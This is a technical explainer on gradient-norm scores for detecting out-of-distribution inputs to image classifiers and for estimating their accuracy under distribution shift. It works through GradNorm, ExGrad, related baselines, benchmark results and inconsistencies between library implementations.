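# Gradient-norm scores for out-of-distribution detection and for estimating accuracy under distribution shift

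## What do out-of-distribution detection and accuracy estimation each try to find out?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples and then run it on unlabelled inputs, which often differ from the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging single inputs that do not come from the training distribution. Accuracy estimation means predicting what share of a whole unlabelled test set the classifier gets right. Researchers have used almost the same quantity for both tasks, the size of the classifier's gradient, which measures how strongly training on a given label would change the classifier's weights. A large gradient counts as a sign of an input from the training distribution in GradNorm, a detection score from 2021, but as a sign of high error in GdScore, an accuracy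 score from 2024.

A roadside camera might use a classifier to sort passing traffic into cars, buses and bicycles. If a horse walks past, none of the three labels is right, but the classifier still outputs one of them, possibly with high confidence. OOD detection tries to catch this one photograph so that the operator can send it to a person.

Now suppose that grime builds up on the lens and blurs every photograph for a month. Each one still shows a car, a bus or a bicycle, so each still has a correct label. If the operator threw the photographs out, they would lose a month of traffic counts that may be usable. The operator needs accuracy estimation, which tries to find out whether accuracy has dropped from 95% to 92% or all the way to 60%, preferably without paying anyone to label thousands of blurred pictures.

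Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, consider two similar cases: a dog-breed app pointed at a sofa, and an outdoor surveillance camera whose images get worse as it ages. They note that the camera's inputs belong to known classes and that there are many of them to judge from. They also note that a change in the images matters little in itself, because the classifier may still be accurate, in which case nothing needs fixing.

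### Kinds of shift, and two meanings of "OOD"

Let $X$ be an input and $Y$ its correct label. The horse is a case of semantic shift because its true class is not on the classifier's list. The blurred month is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of each label given the input, does not. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. If the traffic authority decides that minibuses now count as buses instead of cars, the correct label for the same photograph changes, and this change can't be detected from the pixels.

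Semantic and covariate shift can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes, so a cartoon of a horse would score high on both. *COOkeD* (2025) describes the "near-OOD" test images in detection benchmarks as differing from the training images only in class, and the "far-OOD" images as also differing in appearance, which makes them easier to detect.

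Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) and *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) both use "concept shift" to mean the arrival of new classes. Techapanurak and Okatani describe the ageing camera as an example of "virtual concept drift", a term from research on data streams that means covariate shift.

The two literatures use "OOD" for different things. In detection, it usually means inputs from classes that are not in the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, insist that the OOD images in a benchmark should share no label with the training data. A typical benchmark takes a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, and uses photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. In research on generalization,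 "OOD" covers any difference between the training and test distributions, following the definition Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Accuracy estimation belongs to this second literature, and its "OOD" test sets normally contain the same classes as the training set.

So Yu and colleagues would call a blurred bus OOD, while most people who build detectors would call it in-distribution (ID). *COOkeD* counts such images as ID on the grounds that the classifier should handle them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a detection benchmark, has a "full-spectrum" setting that counts altered images of known classes as ID, to test whether detectors avoid flagging them as OOD.

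Not everyone accepts this. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse anything that departs from its training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) places covariate shifts on a continuum, from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and argues for rejecting inputs on which the model is no longer reliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes the other side. It points out that engineers design networks to keep their predictions the same under covariate shift, so using those predictions to detect such shifts works against the design. The dispute matters less for accuracy estimation, where a shift is relevant only to the extent that it causes errors.

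Concept shift is a much bigger problem for accuracy estimation. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled training data and unlabelled test data determine the test accuracy only if they also determine $P(Y \mid X)$ on the test data. Their counterexample can be adapted to the roadside camera. Suppose the new month's photographs contain more long, boxy vehicles than before. One explanation is covariate shift, in which the mix of photographs has changed but a boxy vehicle is as likely to be a bus as before. The other is label shift, in which the frequency of each class has changed but each class looks the same as before. In that case there are more buses, and an ambiguous boxy vehicle is now more likely to be one. Both explanations fit the same unlabelled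 photographs but imply different error rates for the classifier. Every method of accuracy estimation therefore relies on some assumption about the shift, whether stated or not. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common assumption is still that $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed.

### The two tasks side by side

*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GdScore, contrasts the two tasks roughly as follows.

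| | OOD detection | Accuracy estimation |
|---|---|---|
| What the method receives | One input | A whole unlabelled test set |
| Classes in the shifted data | None in common with training | Same as in training |
| What it returns | ID or OOD | An accuracy, or a score that follows accuracy |
| How researchers grade it | AUROC, FPR95 | R², Spearman correlation, MAE |

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) compare accuracy estimation to ordinary image classification, with a whole dataset in place of a single image and the accuracy on that dataset in place of the label.

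Predicting whether the classifier will get a particular input wrong is a task in between. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) distinguishes it from detecting OOD inputs. Anyone with a perfect error detector could estimate accuracy by counting the errors it finds, but an operator who knows only that 70% of the blurred photographs are classified correctly can't tell which ones.

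### How researchers grade the scores

A detector computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the score should be higher for familiar inputs, and four photographs of known vehicles get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, while two photographs of unknown objects get 0.6 and 0.3. There are eight ways to pair a known photograph with an unknown one, and the known one scores higher in seven of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) equals this share, which is 7/8, or 87.5%. A score that ranks inputs at random gets 50%.

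AUROC involves no threshold, but a deployed system needs one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the percentage of OOD photographs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID photographs pass. Lower is better. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found an average FPR95 of over 60% for scores based on the classifier's outputs.

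Accuracy estimation needs measures that work across many test sets. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy in four different months is 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and a score for those months is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The four points lie on a straight line, so R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line accounts for, is 1. Spearman correlation depends only on rank order. Here it is −1, because accuracy falls every time the score rises. (Xie and colleagues report its absolute value, which removes the direction.) If the last score were 10 instead of 4, the order would be the same and Spearman correlation would stay at −1, but a straight line would fit less well and R² would drop to 0.78.

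Neither measure requires the score to be a percentage. Converting a score of 3 into "about 70% accurate" requires fitting a line that relates score to accuracy, using shifted test sets with known accuracy. Deng and Zheng made such sets by swapping the backgrounds of labelled images and altering properties such as colour and rotation. They made 3,000 for digit recognition alone. Garg and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because the relation between score and accuracy can differ between kinds of shift, so a line fitted to one kind may give wrong estimates for another.

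They prefer methods that output an accuracy directly, and they grade them by mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. If the estimates for the four months are 85%, 78%, 74% and 50%, the gaps are 5, 2, 4 and 10 percentage points, and the MAE is 5.25 points. MAE is the measure closest to what the camera's operator cares about. A high R² shows that a usable line exists for the test sets in the experiment, but it doesn't show whether the operator could have known that line in advance.

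### What happens inside the classifier

A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns the photograph into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h$. The last linear layer then multiplies $h$ by one set of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, which gives one number per class, the logit $z_k = w_k \cdot h$. (Many networks also add a constant per class.) Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

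$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a photograph has the feature vector $h = (2, 1)$ and logits of 2, 1 and 0 for car, bus and bicycle. The softmax output is $p = (0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$. The model predicts "car", and its confidence, the largest probability, is 0.67.

The softmax also causes the problem with the horse. The probabilities for cars, buses and bicycles have to add up to 1, so none is left for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

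To train the network, engineers need a measure of how wrong its output is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which compares $p$ with a target distribution $t$:

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$$

In training, the target puts all its weight on the true class, so the loss is $-\ln p$ for that class. The loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a car and 2.41 if it shows a bicycle.

The gradient of this loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in small steps in the opposite direction to the gradient. In the last layer, the weight that connects feature $j$ to class $k$ has slope $(p_k - t_k)h_j$. With two features and three classes, there are six such slopes.

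A norm reduces such a list to a single number that measures its size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. In the example, the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is 2.01 if the target is "car" and 5.46 if the target is "bicycle", for the same photograph and network. Unlabelled data lacks the true target, so computing a gradient requires a substitute. GradNorm spreads the target evenly over all classes, and GdScore uses labels taken from the classifier's own predictions or drawn at random.

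### Scores that do without gradients

Gradient scores have simpler alternatives. For single inputs, the oldest baseline is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence (0.67 for the photograph above). On CIFAR-10, it separated ID images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%.

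The energy score is computed from the logits as $E = -\ln \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, which gives −2.41 in the example. Under the rule Yang and colleagues describe, lower energy means ID. Adding 1 to every logit lowers the energy by 1 but leaves the softmax output unchanged, so two inputs with the same confidence can have different energies.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the outputs and looks at the feature vector. It fits a bell-shaped cloud to the training features of each class, with centre $\mu_c$ and a spread $\Sigma$ that the classes may share, and measures how far the new feature vector lies from the nearest cloud:

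$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The most obvious way to estimate accuracy on a whole test set is to average the model's confidence. If the mean confidence over the blurred month is 0.83, the estimated accuracy is 83%. This works only if average confidence matches accuracy on the shifted data, and it often does not.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, uses labelled data from the original distribution to find the confidence threshold at which the share of inputs above it equals the accuracy. If accuracy on clear photographs is 95%, the threshold is set so that 95% of them lie above it. If only 71% of the blurred photographs do, the estimate for that month is 71%. A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, another measure of how concentrated the softmax output is. After the researchers had adjusted the confidences to fit the original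 data, this variant had an MAE of 0.8 points on natural shifts of ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On Living-17, where the test images came from subgroups of the known classes that were missing from training, the variant's MAE was lower than that of average confidence but still large, at 11.4 points compared with 26.1.

The Fréchet distance compares the mean and covariance of the feature vectors in the test set with those in the training set. A larger distance should mean lower accuracy. Deng and Zheng found a Spearman correlation of about −0.91 between this distance and accuracy across the test sets they constructed.

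All of these estimates depend on the model under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) identifies this as a shared weakness, because distribution shift can bias the predictions that the estimates rely on. Projection norm (ProjNorm) has the same dependence. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the method labels the test set with the classifier's own predictions, trains the network further on those labels, and measures how far the weights move. This takes many gradient steps through the whole network, whereas GdScore needs only the first gradient of the last layer.

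## How is a gradient norm turned into an out-of-distribution score?

An OOD score is a single number, but the gradient of a classifier's last layer has about two million entries when there are 1,000 classes and 2,048 features. GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), reduces the gradient to one number. Huang, Geng and Li compute the gradient for a trained classifier as if the right answer for the input were "all classes equally likely", then add up the absolute values of its entries. They treat a high total as a sign that the input is in-distribution.

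### Splitting the gradient into two factors

Writing out the softmax inside the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \ln p_k = \ln \sum_j \exp(z_j) - \sum_k t_k z_k$$

The second form holds because the targets $t_k$ add up to 1. As the logit $z_k$ increases, the first term rises at the rate $p_k$ and the subtracted sum rises at the rate $t_k$. The slope of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is therefore $p_k - t_k$, the predicted probability minus the target.

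The logit is $z_k = w_k \cdot h$, so a small increase in the weight $w_{kj}$ raises $z_k$ by $h_j$ times as much. Multiplying the two rates gives the slope for that weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = (p_k - t_k)\,h_j$$

The table of slopes is the outer product of $p - t$ and $h$: every row is the same feature vector, multiplied by the gap for one class. This makes the L1 norm easy to compute, because the absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values:

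$$\sum_{k,j} |(p_k - t_k)\,h_j| = \Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k |p_k - t_k|\Big)$$

One factor depends only on the features, and the other only on the softmax output and the target. In the roadside example, $h = (2, 1)$ has an L1 norm of 3, and the gaps for the target "car" add up to 0.67, so the product is the 2.01 found earlier. The gradient's L2 norm is likewise the product of the L2 norms of $h$ and $p - t$. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on all the weights between that layer and the output, so its norm has no formula this simple.

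### The uniform target

GradNorm sets every $t_k$ to $1/C$. Huang and colleagues present the loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the uniform distribution $u$ and the softmax output $p$ it is

$$D(u \,\|\, p) = \sum_k \frac{1}{C} \ln \frac{1/C}{p_k} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \ln p_k - \ln C$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss with a uniform target. The second, $\ln C$, does not depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero. The divergence and the cross-entropy therefore have the same gradient, and a programmer can use an ordinary cross-entropy function. *DAVIS* (2026) gives the same recipe, which is to compute the divergence, take its gradient (typically for the last layer only), and take the L1 norm.

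The order of the two distributions in the divergence affects the score. The reversed divergence $D(p \,\|\, u)$ is also zero for a uniform prediction and large for a confident one, but its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k(\ln p_k - \sum_j p_j \ln p_j)$, which shrinks to zero as the classifier approaches certainty. A score based on that gradient would be lowest for both the least and the most confident predictions.

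With the order that Huang and colleagues use, the score is

$$S(x) = \Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{C}\big|\Big)$$

Suppose a classifier has four classes and an input's feature vector has an L1 norm of 10. If the softmax output is $(0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03)$, the gaps from 0.25 are 0.66, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.22. They add up to 1.32, and multiplying by the norm gives a score of 13.2. If the output is $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, the gaps add up to 0.30 and the score is 3.0. A uniform output scores 0, and an output that puts all the probability on one class scores 15.

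These comparisons hold the features fixed. If the confident prediction came with a feature norm of 2 instead of 10, it would score 2.6, which is less than the hesitant prediction's score. So GradNorm could flag the horse from the roadside camera as out-of-distribution even when the classifier gives "bus" a probability of 91%, provided that horses produce features with a small norm.

With many classes, the second factor can stay high even when confidence falls. For 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction gives a factor of 1.998. If the classifier instead gives two breeds of dog a probability of 0.5 each, its confidence halves but the factor only drops to 1.996. The factor falls substantially when the probability spreads over hundreds of classes, such as to 1.0 for an even spread over 500. So GradNorm barely penalises an image for looking like two or three known classes at once.

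The gradient for a uniform target equals the average of the gradients for all $C$ possible labels. When the softmax output is uniform, the gradients for the individual labels are nonzero but cancel out, so their average is zero. They don't cancel when the output is concentrated on one class. Huang and colleagues see this use of all the labels as an advantage over a loss that involves only one.

### Tests on ImageNet

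The main experiment used a ResNetv2-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The OOD images came from four collections, restricted to classes that ImageNet lacks, so the experiment tests semantic shift. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude covariate shift from their aims because they hold that a classifier should generalise to altered images of known classes. The table gives the FPR95 they report, in percent, where lower is better.

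| OOD images | GradNorm | Energy | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 50.03 | 64.91 | 63.69 | 96.34 |
| SUN (scenes) | 46.48 | 65.33 | 79.98 | 88.43 |
| Places (scenes) | 60.86 | 73.02 | 81.44 | 89.75 |
| Textures | 61.42 | 80.87 | 82.73 | 52.23 |
| Average | 54.70 | 71.03 | 76.96 | 81.69 |

GradNorm's average FPR95 is 54.70%, which is 16.33 points better than that of the energy score, the strongest alternative. Its lead in AUROC is smaller, at 86.31% against 82.74%. On textures, the Mahalanobis distance has a better FPR95 than GradNorm but a worse AUROC. GradNorm's average FPR95 also means that more than half of the OOD images are still classified as in-distribution, far more than an operator would want.

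In the same comparison on DenseNet-121, which has a different design, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 41.00%, compared with 51.29% for energy, while the AUROCs were almost the same (88.07% and 87.30%). GradNorm's advantage on this network is mostly at the strict threshold used for FPR95.

GradNorm also needs no OOD images or further training, and the last layer's gradient takes almost no computation. The Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, requires collecting features for the entire training set first.

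### Which design choices matter

Huang and colleagues varied the design one choice at a time. The choice of layer makes a large difference:

| Gradient taken from | Average AUROC (%) | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 86.31 | 54.70 |
| All layers | 81.14 | 69.35 |
| Block 4 | 85.11 | 65.07 |
| Block 3 | 78.11 | 71.73 |
| Block 2 | 76.63 | 74.34 |
| Block 1 (nearest the input) | 76.41 | 73.52 |

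Taking the gradient norm over all layers gives a much worse FPR95, even though it includes the last layer, presumably because the entries from earlier layers far outnumber the useful ones.

The choice of norm matters even more. Replacing L1 with L2 raised the FPR95 by about 22 points, and the L∞ norm, which keeps only the largest entry, performed worst. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because L1 treats all entries equally while higher norms emphasise the largest. The formula supports this. If a 1,000-class model splits its probability evenly between two breeds of dog instead of putting it all on one, the L2 version of the second factor falls from 1.00 to 0.71, while the L1 version hardly changes. An L2 score is therefore more likely to flag an image of an ordinary dog as out-of-distribution when its breed is unclear.

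Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the logits before the softmax. Higher temperatures make the output probabilities more even. Among the values tested, from 0.5 to 1,024, the best was 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperatures to the second factor approaching zero, but this can't be the full explanation, since shrinking every score in the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. High temperatures also change what the factor measures, making it proportional to the average distance of the logits from their mean. At very low temperatures, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to one class for every input, so the factor is almost constant and only the feature norm separates the inputs.

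Another ablation replaced the uniform target with the predicted class. This reverses the ranking in the four-class example, and the confident prediction scores 1.8 while the less confident one scores 12. The same reversal occurred on real images, with smaller gradients for ID images than for OOD ones. The experimenters therefore negated this score before comparing it with GradNorm. The negated scores for ID and OOD images still overlapped heavily, and their FPR95 on the SUN images was 48.35 points worse than GradNorm's.

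They also tested the two factors separately. The feature norm alone had an average FPR95 of 71.00%, and the output factor alone had 73.18%. Each is about as good as the energy score, and their product is far better than either. They have different strengths: the output factor does better on plants and animals, the feature norm on SUN scenes and textures. GradNorm also beat the KL divergence itself, which shows that the gain doesn't come just from measuring how far the output is from uniform. (Both factors are available without computing a gradient, which raises the question of whether the gradient contributes anything.)

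Network size also affected the results. Within one family of networks, the average FPR95 rose from 55.84% for a 101-layer network of normal width to 66.20% for one three times as wide. Huang and colleagues conclude that GradNorm suits networks of moderate size.

### Later benchmarks

The later benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* covers four training sets and reports results for near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. The table gives AUROC in percent, and a random score would get 50.

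| Training set | GradNorm, near | Energy, near | GradNorm, far | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.90 | 87.58 | 57.55 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.13 | 80.91 | 69.14 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 72.75 | 82.50 | 84.26 | 90.86 |
| ImageNet-1K | 72.96 | 75.89 | 90.25 | 89.47 |

In the eight comparisons, GradNorm beats energy only for far-OOD images on the full ImageNet, the setting closest to the original experiment. On CIFAR-10 it is barely better than chance.

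That last result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which GradNorm had an average AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. The original test used a ResNet-20, which despite its name has far fewer weights than the ResNet-18 in OpenOOD, so OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 result may be another case of larger networks doing worse. Nobody has isolated the effect of network size, though, and some of the OOD images also differed.

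Another possible explanation is neural collapse, a state in which the feature vectors of each class cluster tightly around their average and the last-layer weights line up with those averages. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many detectors across networks and training methods and found that gradient-based scores were more competitive when collapse was weaker. A network trained to 95% accuracy on ten classes, like the one in OpenOOD, might well be strongly collapsed, but they did not examine that network.

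Either way, the formula guarantees only that inputs with strong features and concentrated outputs score higher. Whether those inputs are also the familiar ones depends on the network and the images.

### The opposite expectation

Before GradNorm, researchers who used gradients to measure uncertainty expected unfamiliar inputs to have larger gradients. In training, a large gradient means that fitting an example requires a large change to the weights, and an unfamiliar input seems likely to need a larger change than a familiar one.

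*Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) calls this change "re-learning stress". It uses gradients from all layers to separate correct predictions from wrong ones and ID inputs from OOD inputs. The loss takes the predicted class as its label, as *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, explains. The gradients are meant to indicate how much the network would have to relearn if its prediction were true. A wrong prediction should conflict more with what the network has learned, and so require more relearning.

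Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, keep this idea but replace the predicted class with a "confounding label", one unlike any in the training data. In their experiments it is a list of ones, which labels the roadside photograph as a car, a bus and a bicycle all at once. They argue that for a familiar image the network already has the right features and would only need to connect them to the odd label. For an unfamiliar image it would also have to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

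They compute the binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, between the classifier's outputs and the list of ones. They then take the squared L2 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to each set of weights or biases in the network. Finally, they train a small two-layer network to classify each image as familiar or unfamiliar from its list of norms.

Lee and AlRegib tested this expectation in a preliminary experiment. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fed it digits and images from four other collections. The gradients were small for the digits and much larger for the other images. This is an easy case, because handwritten digits are very simple images and the other collections consist of colour photographs.

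In the main experiments, with CIFAR-10 as the training set, the full detector had an AUROC of 99.84% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 97.10% for the best version of the Mahalanobis distance. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many classes, it scored 93.18%, lower than that version's 99.68%. With house numbers as the training set, it scored above 99.7% on all three OOD collections.

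They also used the detector to find corrupted images, which are a covariate shift. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur, snow and similar damage, its AUROC was at least 99.75% for every reported type and severity of damage. Results on a set of traffic signs varied more. For noise, the AUROC rose from 50.20%, about chance, at the mildest level to 94.81% at the most severe.

These figures don't show that unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients, because the small network learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images and could use any pattern in the norms, including smaller ones for unfamiliar images. It also trained on images from the same OOD collection that it later had to detect. An operator who doesn't know what will walk past the camera can't collect such images in advance. Huang and colleagues make this second criticism, and they rebuilt the detector with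 random noise in place of the OOD training images. On the ImageNet benchmark, its average FPR95 was 15.45 points worse than GradNorm's.

*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) restates the expectation in terms of missing features. For example, a network trained only on the digits 0 and 6 learns to detect curves, so it has no feature for the straight line in a 1 and can only represent it with curves. The paper uses "purview" for the extra capacity the network would need to represent such inputs, and takes the size of the gradient as a measure of it. It reports AUROC gains over earlier methods of up to 2.7% for OOD images, 19.8% for adversarial images (altered to fool the classifier) and 35.6% for corrupted images.

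Much of the conflict with GradNorm comes from the choice of target, because the gradient measures the change needed to reach that target. When the target is the predicted class, a network that is already nearly certain needs little change, so the gradient is small. A uniform target gives a large gradient when the network has strong features and a confident prediction, because it would have to change a lot to assign every class equal probability.

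This does not fully settle the matter for Lee and AlRegib, because a list of ones also favours no class. Their argument is about the earlier layers, where the new features would have to form. Huang and colleagues compared layers using a uniform target, and ID images had larger gradients than OOD images in most pairs, even in the block nearest the input, where the AUROC was 76.41%. Over all layers together, it was 81.14%. These ImageNet results go against Lee and AlRegib's expectation, though the loss and the norm differed from theirs. On MNIST, their expectation held.

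### Several methods called GradNorm

The two approaches are easy to confuse because both are called "GradNorm". In pytorch-ood, a Python library of detectors, the class with that name implements a simplified version of Lee and AlRegib's method. According to *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*, this version leaves out the trained network, adds up all the squared norms, and treats a high total as a sign of an OOD input. The maintainers warn that the AUROC tends to fall to about 0.5, which is chance, when the ID and OOD images are similarly complex.

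Huang and colleagues' score is called GradNormKL in the pytorch-ood library. According to *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl*, the detector returns the negative L1 norm because every detector in the library gives higher scores to OOD inputs. It uses all layers by default, so anyone who wants the recommended version has to restrict it to the last layer.

The code for GradNormKL computes a somewhat different score from the one in the 2021 paper. It feeds the softmax output into a binary cross-entropy with a target of $1/C$ for each class. That loss has terms in $\ln(1 - p_k)$ as well as $\ln p_k$, so its slope with respect to a logit is not exactly $p_k - 1/C$. In the four-class example, the two inputs would get 25.6 and 4.5 (before the minus sign) instead of 13.2 and 3.0. The order is the same here, but the ratio between the output factors is different, so two inputs with different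 feature norms could swap places in the ranking.

The class called GradNorm has the matching loss. It uses a target of 1 for every class, so the terms in $\ln(1 - p_k)$ vanish and leave $-\sum_k \ln p_k$, which is $C$ times the cross-entropy with a uniform target. Another library, detectors, also uses this loss for its GradNorm, which does follow the 2021 paper. Its scores are $C$ times larger than the paper's, but the ranking is the same.

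*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name GradNorm for the L2 norm of the gradient with respect to the input, with the predicted class as the label, and credits this score to Huang and colleagues. This gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in each pixel, with the weights held fixed. The paper describes the norm as larger for OOD inputs.

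*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) describes GradNorm as using gradients of the log-likelihood, without mentioning the uniform target. It credits Huang and colleagues with showing that GradNorm detects misclassifications, although their experiments were on OOD detection, and cites other work for the claim that OOD inputs have larger gradients. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora* (2025) introduces GradNormIR, a method for finding documents that a search system can't handle well. GradNormIR uses the gradient of a contrastive loss, which is lower when the system places matching texts close together.

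| Method | Gradient with respect to | Target | Norm | A large norm means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm of Huang and colleagues | Last-layer weights | Uniform | L1 | ID |
| GradNorm in pytorch-ood | All weights and biases, by default | 1 for every class | Squared L2 | OOD |
| GradNormKL in pytorch-ood | All weights and biases, by default | $1/C$ for every class | L1 | ID |
| GradNorm as described by Jaziri and colleagues | Input | Predicted class | L2 | OOD |

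The risk of error is greatest with pytorch-ood's GradNorm. An engineer who mistakes it for Huang and colleagues' method and restricts it to the last-layer weights gets $C^2$ times the square of the L2 version of their score. A high value then marks an image as out-of-distribution, whereas in their method it marks the image as in-distribution. On a network where familiar images have larger gradients, the detector would flag the familiar images and accept the unfamiliar ones.

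## Do gradients add anything that features and softmax outputs lack?

Since GradNorm is a feature norm times an output factor, a programmer can get the exact score from an ordinary run of the network without backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that GradNorm works only because it combines information about features with information about outputs, and that earlier explanations of why gradients reveal unfamiliar inputs are wrong. They allow that gradients may hold other useful information, but they don't think existing methods had used it.

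The point about backpropagation follows from algebra, but we need experiments to find out whether the earlier explanations are wrong and whether some other gradient score could do better.

### ExGrad, a second gradient score

Igoe and colleagues note that GradNorm's output factor is twice the total variation distance between the softmax output and the uniform distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of classes. For the four-class output $(0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03)$, that set is the first class alone, and the distance is $0.91 - 0.25 = 0.66$, half of the 1.32 found earlier.

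ExGrad is another score, built to test whether there is anything special about how GradNorm combines gradients. GradNorm averages the gradients for all labels with equal weight, then takes the norm of that average. ExGrad first takes the norm of each label's gradient, then averages the norms, weighting each label by the probability the model gives it.

In the last layer, this score also splits into two factors. If the label is class $k$, the gap between output and target for that class is $1 - p_k$. The gaps for the other classes are simply their probabilities, which also add up to $1 - p_k$. The L1 norm of the gradient is therefore $2(1 - p_k)$ times the L1 norm of the features. Weighting by $p_k$ and adding up over the classes gives

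$$S(x) = 2\Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\Big)$$

Each term $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $p_k$. The sum is 0 when the model is certain and largest when the output is uniform. With a feature norm of 10, the confident output above has an ExGrad score of 3.4, and the hesitant output $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ has a score of 14.4. Their GradNorm scores were 13.2 and 3.0. ExGrad ranks the two outputs in the opposite order, so a high ExGrad score counts as a sign of an OOD input.

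ExGrad's two factors therefore work against each other on networks where familiar images have larger feature norms, a problem GradNorm doesn't have. The feature factor raises the ExGrad score of familiar images, while their confident outputs lower it.

### Comparisons with scores that skip the gradient

For the small-scale tests, Igoe and colleagues used public classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects). Each dataset served in turn as the training distribution, with the other two as OOD data, which makes six pairs. For the large-scale test, they used the ImageNet network and the four OOD collections that Huang and colleagues had used for GradNorm. The table gives average AUROC in percent, with gradients taken in the last layer only.

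| Score | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm's output factor alone | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| ExGrad's output factor alone | 93.3 | 79.9 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Feature norm × maximum softmax probability | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| Feature norm × energy | 89.6 | 87.9 |

On the small pairs, GradNorm does better on average without its feature norm, but the effect varies widely between pairs. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as OOD data, the feature norm raises the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. With house numbers as the training set and handwritten digits as OOD data, it lowers the AUROC from 81.1% to 73.5%. A gap of 2.9 points across six pairs is weak evidence that the output factor alone is the better detector in general, but Igoe and colleagues only need to show that it's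 no worse than full GradNorm.

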